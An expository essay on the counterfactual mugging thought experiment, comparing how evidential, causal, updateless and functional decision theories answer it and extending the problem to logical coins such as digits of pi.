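# Counterfactual mugging and agents that choose a policy with little computation before running it with more

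## The offer, the payoffs and the ideas needed to discuss them

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and wants. A stranger who never lies and can predict your behaviour asks you for money because you lost a coin toss. If you had won, the stranger would have paid you far more, but only if they predicted that you would hand over the money after losing. The problem puts two principles in conflict. Most people agree that you should act on everything you know, but many also feel that you should act as you would have wanted to commit yourself to act before you knew it.

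The name and the standard numbers come from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a short post on the web forum LessWrong. The stranger, whom Nesov calls Omega, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. You can pay or refuse. Omega adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you would have paid the $100 on tails.

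Nesov sets conditions that rule out easy answers. Omega is perfectly honest and you know it, so you can't refuse on the ground that the toss never happened or that the $10,000 never existed. Omega can also work out what you would do on tails even when the coin lands heads and it never asks you. Paying changes nothing else in the world, and it can't earn you goodwill because you will never meet Omega again. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed. On the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, a toss might come out both ways in different branches, and your $100 might then gain $10,000 for someone very like you in another branch. Nesov rules out this reason to pay in a postscript, which tells the reader to assume that the coin gives the same result in nearly all branches.

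One reader replied with a more everyday case. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, only two tickets remain, and your friend Bob buys one for you while you are out. It loses, and Bob wants his $100 back. Two other readers thought you owe him the money. But the case differs from Omega's offer in two ways. You will deal with Bob again, but not with Omega. Omega would also have kept the prize if you were the sort of person who doesn't pay, while nothing in the story suggests that Bob would have kept a winning ticket from you for that reason.

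### The numbers

Before the toss, the two ways of responding to Omega look like this.

| What you do if Omega asks | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The top right figure is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

Paying can still have the higher expected value when Omega is unreliable or the coin is biased. Suppose Omega's predictions are right only with probability *q*. An agent that pays then expects 0.5 × *q* × $10,000 − $50, and one that refuses expects 0.5 × (1 − *q*) × $10,000. Paying is better whenever *q* is above 0.505, so Omega only has to predict slightly better than chance. If Omega is perfect but the coin lands tails with probability *t*, paying is worth $10,000 × (1 − *t*) − $100 × *t*, which stays positive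 until *t* reaches about 0.990. With a coin that lands tails 99 times in 100, paying is still worth $1. Paying looks bad only when the agent is nearly certain of tails, and the agent becomes fully certain once Omega announces the result.

### Acts, policies and updating

An act is something you do at a particular moment, such as handing over $100. A policy is a rule that fixes what you do for each thing you might observe. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defines policies as mappings from observations to actions. In Omega's game, you have nothing to decide if the coin lands heads, so there are only two policies, "pay if Omega asks" and "refuse if Omega asks". Whether you get the $10,000 must depend on your policy rather than your act of paying, because you never pay in the world where Omega hands out the money.

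Expected utility is the usual measure for comparing options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard definition, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If dollars stand in for utility, the $4,950 is an expected utility.

The weights change when you learn something. The ordinary rule for changing them is conditioning, also known as updating. When you become certain of a proposition, your new degree of belief in anything else equals your old degree of belief in it conditional on that proposition. Before the toss, you give heads a probability of 0.5. When Omega says "tails", the probability of heads drops to 0, and the value of paying becomes 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100. Paying was the better option before the toss, and refusing is now better under the same formula, only because the probabilities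 have changed.

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) use *ex ante* to refer to what the agent would have wanted to commit to before it found itself in the problem. They allow that earlier time to be hypothetical, and in the mugging it has to be, because you never weighed your options, knowing the rules, before the coin landed.

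If you had, you could have used a precommitment, an arrangement made in advance that forces your later choice or changes your incentives. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party under which you lose $1,000 if Omega asks for the $100 and you refuse. On tails you would then lose $100 by paying and $1,000 by refusing, so you would pay. In an older, classic example, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer for the sirens when he hears them. Unlike the sirens' song, which changes what Ulysses wants, Omega's announcement changes only what you know.

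The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes several ways of planning ahead, which would lead to different behaviour if the agent had advance notice of Omega's game. A naive planner resolves to pay but overlooks that on tails he will want to keep his money. A sophisticated planner foresees the temptation and buys the contract, which is worth up to $4,950 to him. A resolute planner skips the contract and pays on tails anyway, because paying was part of the best plan. The encyclopedia's discussion is sceptical of the resolute planner, because it is unclear what it would mean to choose against your own preferences in order to honour a plan. This objection is stronger in Nesov's version, since you never made the plan.

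### Why the two standard theories refuse

Most of the literature on problems like this one starts from two theories, which differ over the meaning of the question "What would happen if I did this?"

An agent that follows evidential decision theory picks the act that it would be happiest to learn it had performed. It treats its own act as a further piece of evidence about the world. In the notation of Yudkowsky and Soares, it chooses the act *a* that maximises

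E(V | OBS = *x*, ACT = *a*),

the expected utility V given both the observation *x* and the act. In the mugging, *x* includes Omega's report that the coin landed tails. To learn that you had paid would be evidence that you are someone Omega would have rewarded on heads, which would be splendid news if heads were still possible. It isn't. Among the cases that remain, the ones in which you pay leave you $100 poorer, so the evidential agent refuses.

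An agent that follows causal decision theory asks instead what its act would bring about. It maximises

E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*).

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means setting the act directly and changing only what the act causes. Handing over the money now causes the agent to lose $100. It has no effect on a coin that has already landed, or on what Omega would have done if the coin had landed the other way, so the causal agent also refuses.

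The formulas treat the act differently, but both condition on the observation *x*, which is enough to make both agents refuse to pay. Without *x*, the agents can disagree. Suppose Omega has already made its prediction and asks, before revealing the coin, whether you will pay if it landed tails. The evidential agent says yes, because it expects $4,950 conditional on that answer. The causal agent says no, because its answer can't affect the prediction, and agreeing costs an expected $50 whatever Omega predicted. Once the coin is revealed to be tails, the evidential agent refuses too.

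A causal agent wants to precommit only if the commitment can still influence the prediction. Cooper and colleagues give the example of a predictor that reads an agent's DNA at birth. At any time after its birth, a causal agent sees no use in binding itself, because it cannot affect the DNA reading on which the prediction is based.

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected-utility maximiser will always seek out free evidence that may bear on its decision. Yet the evidential agent would rather answer with the cup on. If it would refuse after seeing tails, and is known to be going to refuse, looking lowers its expected payoff by $4,950. Good's proof doesn't cover this case, because nobody in his set-up pays you according to how you would react to the evidence.

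### What a predictor is, and where this case parts from Newcomb's

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, introduced predictors to decision theory. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. You choose after the prediction has been made. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the evidential agent expects $990,000 from taking only the opaque box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the opaque box. The causal agent reasons that the contents are already fixed and that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so it takes both.

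This setup requires no magic or backward causation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the predictor and the agent to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that get the same answer to the same sum, though neither affects the other. If the agent is a computer program, the predictor can read it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives a version of the mugging with stakes of $1 and $10, in which Omega uses its access to the agent's source code to check whether the agent would have paid.

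In Newcomb's problem you don't know what is in the opaque box when you choose, so your choice can still be evidence that it holds the million dollars. If the box is transparent and you can see the million, under both standard theories you should take the extra $1,000 as well. The same happens in Parfit's hitchhiker, where a driver who is very good at detecting lies rescues you from the desert only if you will pay her $1,000 in town. Once you are in town, neither theory gives you a reason to pay. So knowing the outcome is enough to make an agent that follows either theory refuse to give up the $1,000. But if you do give it up in these two problems, you have the million dollars or your life. In counterfactual mugging you know that you are in the losing branch. If you pay, you get nothing in return, and the beneficiary is a version of you that you know doesn't exist.

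That last claim may have a gap. If Omega predicts you by running a simulation of you, you might be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues study this idea for Newcomb's problem, where an agent that gives equal credence to being real and being simulated finds, on purely causal grounds, that taking one box is better by $499,500. The same reasoning applies to the mugging. Suppose that on heads Omega simulates you hearing "tails". Then either you or your simulation hears "tails" whichever way the coin lands. A causal agent that thinks it equally likely to be either one, and that would care about the real one's money if it were the simulation, values paying at $4,950. I don't think this dissolves Nesov's problem, since he stipulates that the coin really did land tails and that Omega's word can be trusted.

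Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game with the same structure as counterfactual mugging but no superhuman predictor. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that it is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a Low card, *p* is 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she shows her Low cards, he infers that a hidden card is High. She then loses a dollar whenever she draws High, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, *p* is always 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a Low card therefore means accepting a certain loss of 25 cents for the sake of a High card she didn't draw, which is equivalent to paying Omega. People do something similar when they keep quiet about something harmless so that their silence on another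 occasion will reveal nothing.

A causal decision theorist can grant all this and still refuse to pay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in Newcomb's problem, such a theorist may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box even though taking one box is irrational. By the same reasoning, you should be glad to be a payer, but paying is still a mistake. Defenders of updateless decision theory, under which an agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it learned how things turned out, don't think paying is a mistake.

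Both camps have so far assumed that you gave tails a probability of 0.5 before the toss. This is easy to defend for an ordinary coin, because no amount of thinking would have told you how it was going to land. But Omega could instead use the parity of some distant digit of pi, which was already fixed and which you could have calculated with enough time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a standard Bayesian agent gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so it would never have given the digit even odds. A reasoner with limited time could have done so until it calculated the digit. Should that reasoner pay when it could have worked out the result in advance?

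## Why updateless theories pay, and the case for refusing

Several decision theories recommend paying Omega when the coin is ordinary. Whether the same answer holds when a digit of pi replaces the coin depends on how each theory reaches it. The best known is updateless decision theory (UDT), whose first version appeared in the LessWrong post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009).

### Worlds as programs that call the agent

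Dai asks you to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm, S, receives a string *X* that holds all its memories and sense data, and returns an output *Y*. If S returns *Y* on *X*, then every program that runs S on *X* gets *Y* too. So does any program that instead runs different code that always gives the same output as S. Omega's model of you is code like this. If the model is accurate, it returns "pay" whenever you do, even though you don't cause it to.

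Dai also treats the physical universe as a program that contains S. S doesn't know which universe it is in, so its designer gives it a list of programs and a utility function over their execution histories, which are the full records of what happens when the programs run. If S's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, this amounts to giving each program a probability and each of its histories a utility.

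McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure out formally. On receiving *X*, the agent computes

EU_X(*Y*) = Σ_E M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × U(*E*)

for every output *Y* it could give, and returns the one with the highest total. Here *E* is one way in which all the programs might run, and U(*E*) is how much the agent values their running that way. M(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that they would run that way if the agent were to return *Y* on input *X*. Dai's name for M is the agent's "mathematical intuition".

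The *X* in this formula is part of the supposition "if I were to return *Y* on *X*". The agent doesn't condition on having received *X*, so the worlds keep the probabilities they had at the start, which is why the theory is updateless.

Dai models the mugging as a short program that takes the coin as its input and starts the agent with $100. On tails, the program runs S on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S pays. On heads, instead of running S on that input, it calls a function that predicts what S would return on "tails", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is that S pays. The agent tries to maximize the average of its final balances in the two runs. With a perfect predictor, the final balances are as follows.

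| Output of S on "tails" | Balance after tails | Balance after heads | Expected balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Paying again has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing. Dai's argument requires only that paying make a favourable prediction sufficiently more likely, so the predictor can be imperfect.

An agent that never updates can still behave as if it had learned from what it sees. Dai illustrates this with an urn that holds five red and five white balls. As someone draws the balls one by one, the agent states the probability that each will be red, and it scores higher the more probability it gave to the colour that came up. Suppose the first ball was red and the agent has to decide what to say next. The worlds in which the first ball was white never run S on the history "red", and nothing in them depends on what S would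 return there, so they don't affect which answer is best. That answer is 4/9, the same as a Bayesian who had updated would give.

In the mugging's heads world, S never runs on "tails" either, but Omega predicts what S would return on "tails", so that world stays in the sum. UDT 1.0 therefore behaves much like an ordinary updating agent except when what happens in another world depends on what the agent does in this one.

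Dai doesn't explain how the mathematical intuition works, or how to translate preferences about the physical universe into preferences about programs. He also treats expected utility as a placeholder when the uncertainty is about mathematics.

### Choosing the whole policy at once

UDT 1.0 chooses the output for each input separately, which causes trouble when the outputs have to be coordinated. In an example Dai found in 2010, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its own number and picks A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if the picks differ and nothing if they match.

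Copy 1 considers what would happen if S returned A on the input "1". The result depends on what S returns on "2", and copy 1 assumes nothing about that, so A and B look equally good. Copy 2 is in the same position. If both copies break ties alphabetically, both pick A and get nothing.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives a case that doesn't depend on a tie. You ask an agent to press a red or a green button. You then erase its memory of the choice, tell it this is its second time choosing, and ask again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture, and it knows these payouts throughout. Suppose it thinks its other instance presses red with probability *r*. Pressing red is then worth $5 × *r* and pressing green $10 × (1 − *r*), so it presses red whenever *r* is above two thirds. An agent that expects itself to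 press red therefore has a good reason to do so, and it can end up with $5 when it could have had $10. If the two requests looked identical to the agent, a single output would determine both choices, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

Dai's repair, UDT 1.1, evaluates whole policies. In McAllister's notation, a policy is a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and the agent computes

EU(*f*) = Σ_E M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

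for every policy it might follow. It then finds the best one, *f**, and when it receives *X*, it returns *f**(*X*). With two copies and two options, there are four policies. Two of them earn the money, "A on 1 and B on 2" and the reverse. They tie, but this tie is harmless. The calculation doesn't depend on the input, so both copies carry out the same calculation, break the tie in the same way and arrive at the same policy. In the button game, "always green" beats "always red" by $5, whatever the agent previously expected of itself.

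In the mugging, only one observation calls for a decision, so UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 both pay.

### Functional decision theory, and the two ideas that make an agent pay

The functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares leads to the same answer. The agent maximises

E(V | do(FDT(*x*) = *a*)),

its expected utility if the function it runs were to return the act *a* on the observation *x*. Where a causal agent sets only its physical act, a functional agent sets the output of the function, and the change carries over to every place where someone computes that function, including Omega's prediction. The observation appears only as the function's input. The agent doesn't condition on it, so heads keeps its probability of 0.5 and paying is again $4,950 better. The formula ranges over single acts, like UDT 1.0, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a version ranging over policies.

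The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects to the supposition inside the "do". If the agent's function returns "pay" on "tails", then to evaluate refusing, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has a value it doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to assign probabilities to outcomes under a mathematical falsehood, and they flag this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz wonders why they don't let the agent suppose "I am the kind of agent who refuses here" instead, which is true of some possible agents. That would be enough for the mugging, because Omega rewards the kind of agent who pays and not the kind who refuses. The agent would still have to ignore how the coin landed.

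Paying thus seems to involve two separable ideas, as Soares and Fallenstein argue for UDT in general in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014). The first is policy selection, which means choosing a policy before taking the observation into account. The second is evaluating a choice by its logical consequences as well as its causal ones. An evidential agent needs only policy selection to pay Omega. If it compares policies without conditioning on tails, it treats being a payer as evidence that Omega will reward it if the coin lands heads. A causal agent needs both ideas if Omega based its prediction on something already fixed, such as a reading of the agent's DNA at birth.

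An agent that selects policies sometimes refuses to pay. Soares and Fallenstein describe an honest researcher who can predict an AI's behavior from its source code. The researcher has a virus that, once released, will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher will release it only if quite sure that the AI will pay. A causal agent pays once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher predicts this and releases the virus. An agent that selects policies refuses, because it sees that the researcher leaves refusers alone. Unlike paying Omega, refusing here benefits the agent in the world it actually lives in.

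### The case for refusing

A refuser can accept every number so far and still deny that the $4,950 matters once the coin has landed. That figure is an average over two worlds, and it was the right one to use before the toss. But you now believe in only one of those worlds, and in that world paying is a pure loss.

Defenders of paying often point out that payers end up richer on average. Imagine 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers, with half of each group getting heads. The payers make a total of 500 × $10,000 − 500 × $100 = $4.95 million, and the refusers make nothing. But among the agents whose coin landed tails, each refuser is $100 richer than each payer. When you are asked to pay, you already know that your coin landed tails, so insisting on counting all the agents assumes the updateless answer.

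It is also hard to show that the refuser is inconsistent. At every moment, it does what is best by its current beliefs. Before the toss, it would have wanted to change how it decides so that it would pay. After hearing "tails", it no longer wants this, at least for the present offer. Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent able to rewrite its own code at some time *t* would become an agent that always follows the policy that looked best from *t*, by causal reasoning. Such an agent does well when a predictor studies it after *t*, but still does badly when the prediction is based on something from before *t*. On this account, a causal refuser that can rewrite itself just after hearing "tails" would choose to keep its $100 today and to pay in muggings where the prediction is still to come, and it would then have no reason to change itself again.

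Soares and Fallenstein think that such an agent is open to exploitation. In their retro blackmail case, the researcher with the virus has a copy of the AI's original source code. The AI can modify itself after the researcher gets the copy but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. A causal agent reasons that changing itself now can't affect how the copied code behaves, so it doesn't change and remains a target. If it is sure that the copy won't make the change either, it would even give up $49 million to avoid the improvement, because it expects the blackmail anyway and would rather pay $100 million than lose $150 million to the virus. This is a strong argument against ignoring predictions made from old information. It is a weaker argument against refusing Omega, because the refuser, unlike the blackmailed agent, doesn't lose money in its actual world.

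Whether an agent should pay seems to depend largely on what it cares about. In Dai's program, the goal is the average of the balances in the heads run and the tails run. An agent with that goal makes no sacrifice by paying on tails, because it also values its balance in the heads run, where it gets $10,000. Demski and colleagues compare UDT to a utilitarian who maximises total welfare, with your possible selves in the place of different people. The obvious reply is that the people a utilitarian helps exist. If you stop caring about the heads version of yourself when you learn that it doesn't exist, Dai's average is no longer your goal.

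The payer can answer that you cared equally about both outcomes before the toss, and that a coin landing tails is a strange reason to change your values. The refuser can reply that its values haven't changed, because it always wanted money in the actual world and has now learned which world that is. So they disagree partly about whether a utility function should cover all the ways the world might have been, each with a fixed weight, or only the world that turns out to be real. Either kind of agent can follow its own standard without contradicting itself.

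### Having wanted to commit

The most natural argument for paying is that you would have wanted to commit yourself to it. Philosophers had debated a similar argument before Nesov's post, in cases with no predictor. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne imagined in 2004 that Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last, and offers them to Eve one at a time. She gains 1/2 from the first piece, 1/4 from the second and so on, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden and she will lose 10. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends at −9. If she could bind herself in advance to stop after some large finite number, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

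Arntzenius and his co-authors concluded that Eve's decision theory is fine and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself in advance. Someone who refuses to pay Omega can offer the same defense. Being able to bind themselves before the toss would have been worth thousands of dollars, and they were unlucky not to have the chance.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this defence. A version of the problem in which the agent can bind itself is a different problem, with more options. Pointing out that the agent would do well there doesn't excuse a theory for what it recommends here. The excuse would be fair if no theory could do better without binding, but Meacham shows how to build one that does. His "cohesive decision theory" tells an agent to perform the act that it would have bound itself to perform. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which fix an act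 for every decision problem the agent might face, by

CoEU(CS) = Σ_i ic(*w_i* : CS) × iu(*w_i*),

where *w_i* is a possible world, iu is the agent's initial utility function, and ic(*w_i* : CS) is its initial credence, or degree of belief, in that world on the supposition that it follows strategy CS. A causal theorist and an evidential theorist can each read that supposition in their own way. The evidential version pays Omega if the agent's initial credence in heads was 0.5, by the same arithmetic as UDT. Meacham's theory has no counterpart to Dai's programs or to logical consequences, but it shares with UDT the rule of judging strategies from a starting point that later evidence doesn't alter.

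Meacham says several people asked him why anyone should do what seemed reasonable by their initial credences rather than their current ones. He thinks this question is hard to turn into an objection. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by your current credences, the questioner is assuming that the standard theory is right. If it means doing what cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is already doing what is reasonable by its current credences. To anyone who simply wants a reason to believe the theory, he answers that it gives the intuitively correct results in cases like Eve's.

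This is a fair reply where intuitions agree, and almost nobody thinks that Eve should get herself expelled. But in the mugging, many people feel strongly that they should keep the $100, so a theory that rests on giving intuitive answers loses some support there. Meacham doesn't claim that his theory always gives intuitive answers. The evidential version recommends taking only one box even when both are transparent and the agent can see the million. The theory also recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar whose atmosphere she enjoys, although she believes that she will start drinking there. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, and the theory evaluates strategies as if she will stick to them.

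Meacham also has to say which credences count as initial. He considers the first ones the agent ever had, but finds that arbitrary. He prefers something like the credences the agent ought to have with no evidence, or those of an ideal subject in its situation. On any of these readings, the credence that an ordinary coin lands heads is 0.5. It is much less clear what an ideal subject who has seen no evidence should think about a digit of pi.

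In 2019 William MacAskill objected to functional decision theory with a case called Bomb, in which sticking to the best policy kills you. You must take one of two boxes. Left contains a bomb that will certainly burn you to death, and Right is safe but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right, and she left a note saying that she did predict this. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. The policy of taking Left saves $100 in nearly every case and kills you only if she errs, so it has the higher expected value unless you value your life at more than about $10^26. Functional decision theory therefore tells you to take Left, even though you can see the bomb. Defenders reply that people who take Left almost never see a bomb. MacAskill thinks the recommendation is plainly wrong because you are already in the case where there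 is one, which is the same argument the refuser makes in counterfactual mugging when only $100 is at stake.

Repeating the game gives you a reason to commit to paying on future coins. Suppose you will meet Omega ten times, with a new coin each time. If you pay whenever asked, you expect to gain $49,500 in total. You lose money only if all ten coins land tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance that would cost you $1,000. Refusing every time is clearly foolish. But a causal agent who hears about the series beforehand can also arrange to pay, as long as Omega hasn't yet made its predictions. Repetition therefore doesn't show that you should pay a stranger you will never meet again for a coin that had already landed when you first heard of the game. The payer can only reply that, on heads, Omega would have rewarded just the agents who pay without advance notice.

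### A mugging on both sides of the coin

The best argument for refusing, that it leaves you better off in the actual world, fails in a variant called the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. Omega tosses a fair coin and asks you for $100 whichever way it lands. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way. Someone who always pays gains $9,900 on either heads or tails, while someone who always refuses gets $0, so the payer is richer in the actual world and not just in a counterfactual one.

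The name comes from the payoffs, which match those of a prisoner's dilemma between the version of you that sees tails and the version that sees heads. If you see tails, your winnings are as follows.

| Your choice on tails | You would pay on heads | You would refuse on heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$9,900 | −$100 |
| Refuse | +$10,000 | $0 |

Refusing is better by $100 in either column, and the same is true if you see heads. An agent that conditions on the coin and treats its choice on the other side as fixed will refuse whichever way the coin lands and get nothing.

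One objection is that an agent could pay here and still refuse in Nesov's version. You are the same person on heads as on tails, and Omega's two requests are mirror images, so whatever persuades you to pay on one side would surely persuade you on the other. An evidential agent that has seen tails can therefore take its own payment as evidence that it would have paid on heads. It compares $9,900 with $0 and pays, even though it has updated on the coin and gives no weight to the heads world. The same agent still refuses in Nesov's mugging, because nothing it would do on heads can earn it money on tails. If the agent gets the $9,900 because it is consistent, the symmetric case doesn't support updatelessness.

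The proposed repair is to make the two requests so different that your answer to one isn't evidence about your answer to the other. Omega might ask for $100 on tails and, on heads, for an afternoon of tedious work that you dislike exactly as much as losing $100. If the two choices are independent, the evidential agent no longer has a reason to agree, so it refuses whichever way the coin lands and gets nothing.

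UDT's recommendation doesn't depend on the two choices matching. Under UDT 1.0, agreeing to Omega's request on tails costs $100 if the coin lands tails and brings in $10,000 if it lands heads. Each outcome has probability 0.5, so the expected gain is $4,950, whatever the agent would do on heads. The same calculation applies to the work, so the UDT agent agrees to both requests and ends up $9,900 better off whichever way the coin lands.

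Choosing a whole policy doesn't help if you update first. Once you know that the coin landed tails, you prefer the policy "refuse on tails, agree on heads", which is worth $10,000 to you. On heads you would prefer the opposite. If you act on these preferences, you refuse whichever way the coin lands and get nothing. Only agents that consider both outcomes of the coin flip, or that can count on making the same choice in both, can get the $9,900.

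The repaired case is probably the best argument that updating can cost an agent money by its own standards, but it doesn't quite settle Nesov's problem. Someone could agree to pay when their willingness to pay on the other side of the coin earns the money back, and refuse otherwise. That rule earns $9,900 in the symmetric game and saves $100 on tails in Nesov's. It forgoes $10,000 on heads in Nesov's game, but that matters only to someone who still counts the heads outcome after seeing tails.

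### A predictor that rewards refusers

If Omega is possible, so is No-mega, a being that tosses its own coin and, on heads, gives you $10,000 only if you would have refused to pay Omega. No-mega never asks you for anything. Critics of paying use it to argue that being a payer has no general advantage, since for any predictor that rewards payers we can imagine another that rewards refusers.

The usual reply is that No-mega matters only if its offers are about as likely as Omega's, and UDT gives the exact threshold. Suppose the agent's prior gives probability *m* to a world with Omega's game and *n* to a world with No-mega's. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 × *m* and the policy of refusing is worth $5,000 × *n*, so paying is better if *n* is less than 0.99 × *m*. Nesov's story contains an Omega and no No-mega, so the agent should pay if its prior matches the story.

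This reply works less well for an agent outside the story. Meeting Omega is excellent evidence that Omega exists, and an ordinary Bayesian would raise *m* accordingly. A UDT agent doesn't. No-mega's gift depends on what the agent would do if Omega asked, so the agent still includes the No-mega world in its calculation when Omega does ask. If the prior made No-mega twice as likely as Omega, a UDT agent would refuse Omega's offer to secure a gift from a being it has no evidence for. A UDT agent therefore pays Omega only if its prior is sensible about predictors it has never met. Dai's theory treats the prior as part of the agent's design and has no rule for correcting a poor one.

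### All the mathematics done in advance

UDT 1.1 has a similar requirement for the agent's mathematics. M must already contain everything the agent will ever work out about the consequences of its policies, because the agent calculates the value of every policy before it receives any input. McAllister notes that once the agent remembers which policy had the highest value, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

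No real agent could evaluate every policy, because even two possible acts and 100 possible observations give 2^100 policies, or about 10^30. Demski and colleagues call it infeasible to build a powerful agent that settles all its responses in one computation, since realistic agents have to do some new thinking in new situations. They find UDT 1.0 more promising in this respect because it considers one response at a time and can remain uncertain about the others. But UDT 1.0 also relies on M, and Dai doesn't say how long M should run before the agent acts on its results.

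The length of M's calculation makes no difference for an ordinary coin, but it can change which policy is best for a distant digit of pi. Suppose the digit's parity counts as tails. If M has already computed the digit, it gives the heads world a probability of 0, and the best policy is to refuse. If M has stopped before reaching the digit and gives each parity a probability of 0.5, the best policy is to pay.

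## When the coin is a mathematical fact

Nesov replaced the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi in a follow-up post, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009). An even digit counts as tails and an odd one as heads. Omega tells you that it has just computed the digit and that it is 8, so it asks you for the $100. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin toss is known as a logical coin.

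If you don't know the digit and have no reason to favour either parity, the payoffs look the same as before, and being a payer is worth $4,950. But unlike the result of a coin toss, the 10,000th digit of pi, which is 8, could not have been different. Omega could also have looked up the digit beforehand and picked an even one, so that payers would be sure to lose money. When a reader raised this, Nesov answered that Omega's decision to run the game doesn't depend on what the digit is. You have to trust that this is true, as you would if Omega offered you a coin it had already looked at.

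### Knowing the program but not its output

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical computer with an input wire and an output wire. You know exactly what algorithm it runs, but you could still be unsure of its output for two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss you didn't see, in which case you have to go and look. Or the computer may be working out the parity of the 87,653rd digit of pi, which you could calculate without looking at anything but haven't yet. The second case is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what you already know but that you haven't yet computed.

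A standard Bayesian is never uncertain in this way, because probability theory requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. In formal logic, every statement implies any true statement. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, so the Bayesian must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2.

This causes trouble for UDT, because an agent that ignores its input may still calculate the digit while it compares policies, and then refuse to pay. Hiding the digit's parity from the agent wouldn't prevent this. To pay, the agent must be updateless about the results of its own computations as well as its observations, which is called logical updatelessness.

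### Surgery on the agent's code

At first sight, an agent that calculates the digit can do even better than one that always pays. A reader of Nesov's original post suggested paying only if you calculate that the digit is odd. If it is even, you keep your $100. If it is odd, Omega simulates you to decide whether to reward you. The simulated you calculates that the digit is odd and pays, so Omega gives you $10,000.

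Nesov replies that an Omega like this is supposed to find out what you would do if the digit were even, but has only found out what you do when it is odd. He then considers the 10,001st digit, which is 5, so Omega now has to decide whether to reward you. Written as a program, your strategy is "if Is_Odd(Pi(n)), give $100", where Pi(n) calculates the *n*th digit. The program pays if Omega runs it unchanged with *n* = 10,001, so Omega must first replace Is_Odd(Pi(n)), which is true, with "false". The altered program doesn't pay, so you don't get the $10,000. Nesov thinks we do the same thing with an ordinary coin when we ask what someone would have done had it landed differently. We replace "heads" with "tails" in their state of mind and leave the rest alone.

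He also suggests treating *n* as random. If Omega might have drawn 10,000 or 10,001, it can find out what you would have done in the other case by running your program with the other number. The program then finds a digit that really is even, and nobody has to suppose anything false about pi. But this turns the logical coin back into an ordinary one, because you are now unsure which number Omega drew, and knowing every digit of pi wouldn't tell you.

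If the index is fixed, Omega has to find the part of your program that it should change. A coin's result might be stored in a single variable, whereas your calculation of a digit could be scattered through thousands of lines of obscure machine code. Nesov answers that the meaning of the question determines which part to change. When you ask what you would do if the digit were even, you are referring to whatever in your mind represents the digit's parity.

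### Writing a successor that pays

The LessWrong post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives the main reason for wanting logical updatelessness. In its example, an AI has to write a program, P, which will face the mugging with the millionth digit of pi as the coin. The AI doesn't have the computing power to calculate the digit, but P will have enough to do so. P's winnings and losses go to the AI.

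All that matters about P is whether it pays when asked. In effect, the AI is deciding whether to accept a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. The AI considers the two outcomes equally likely, so the bet is as good as it was with a coin. It therefore writes a P that pays, including when P has a proof that the digit is even.

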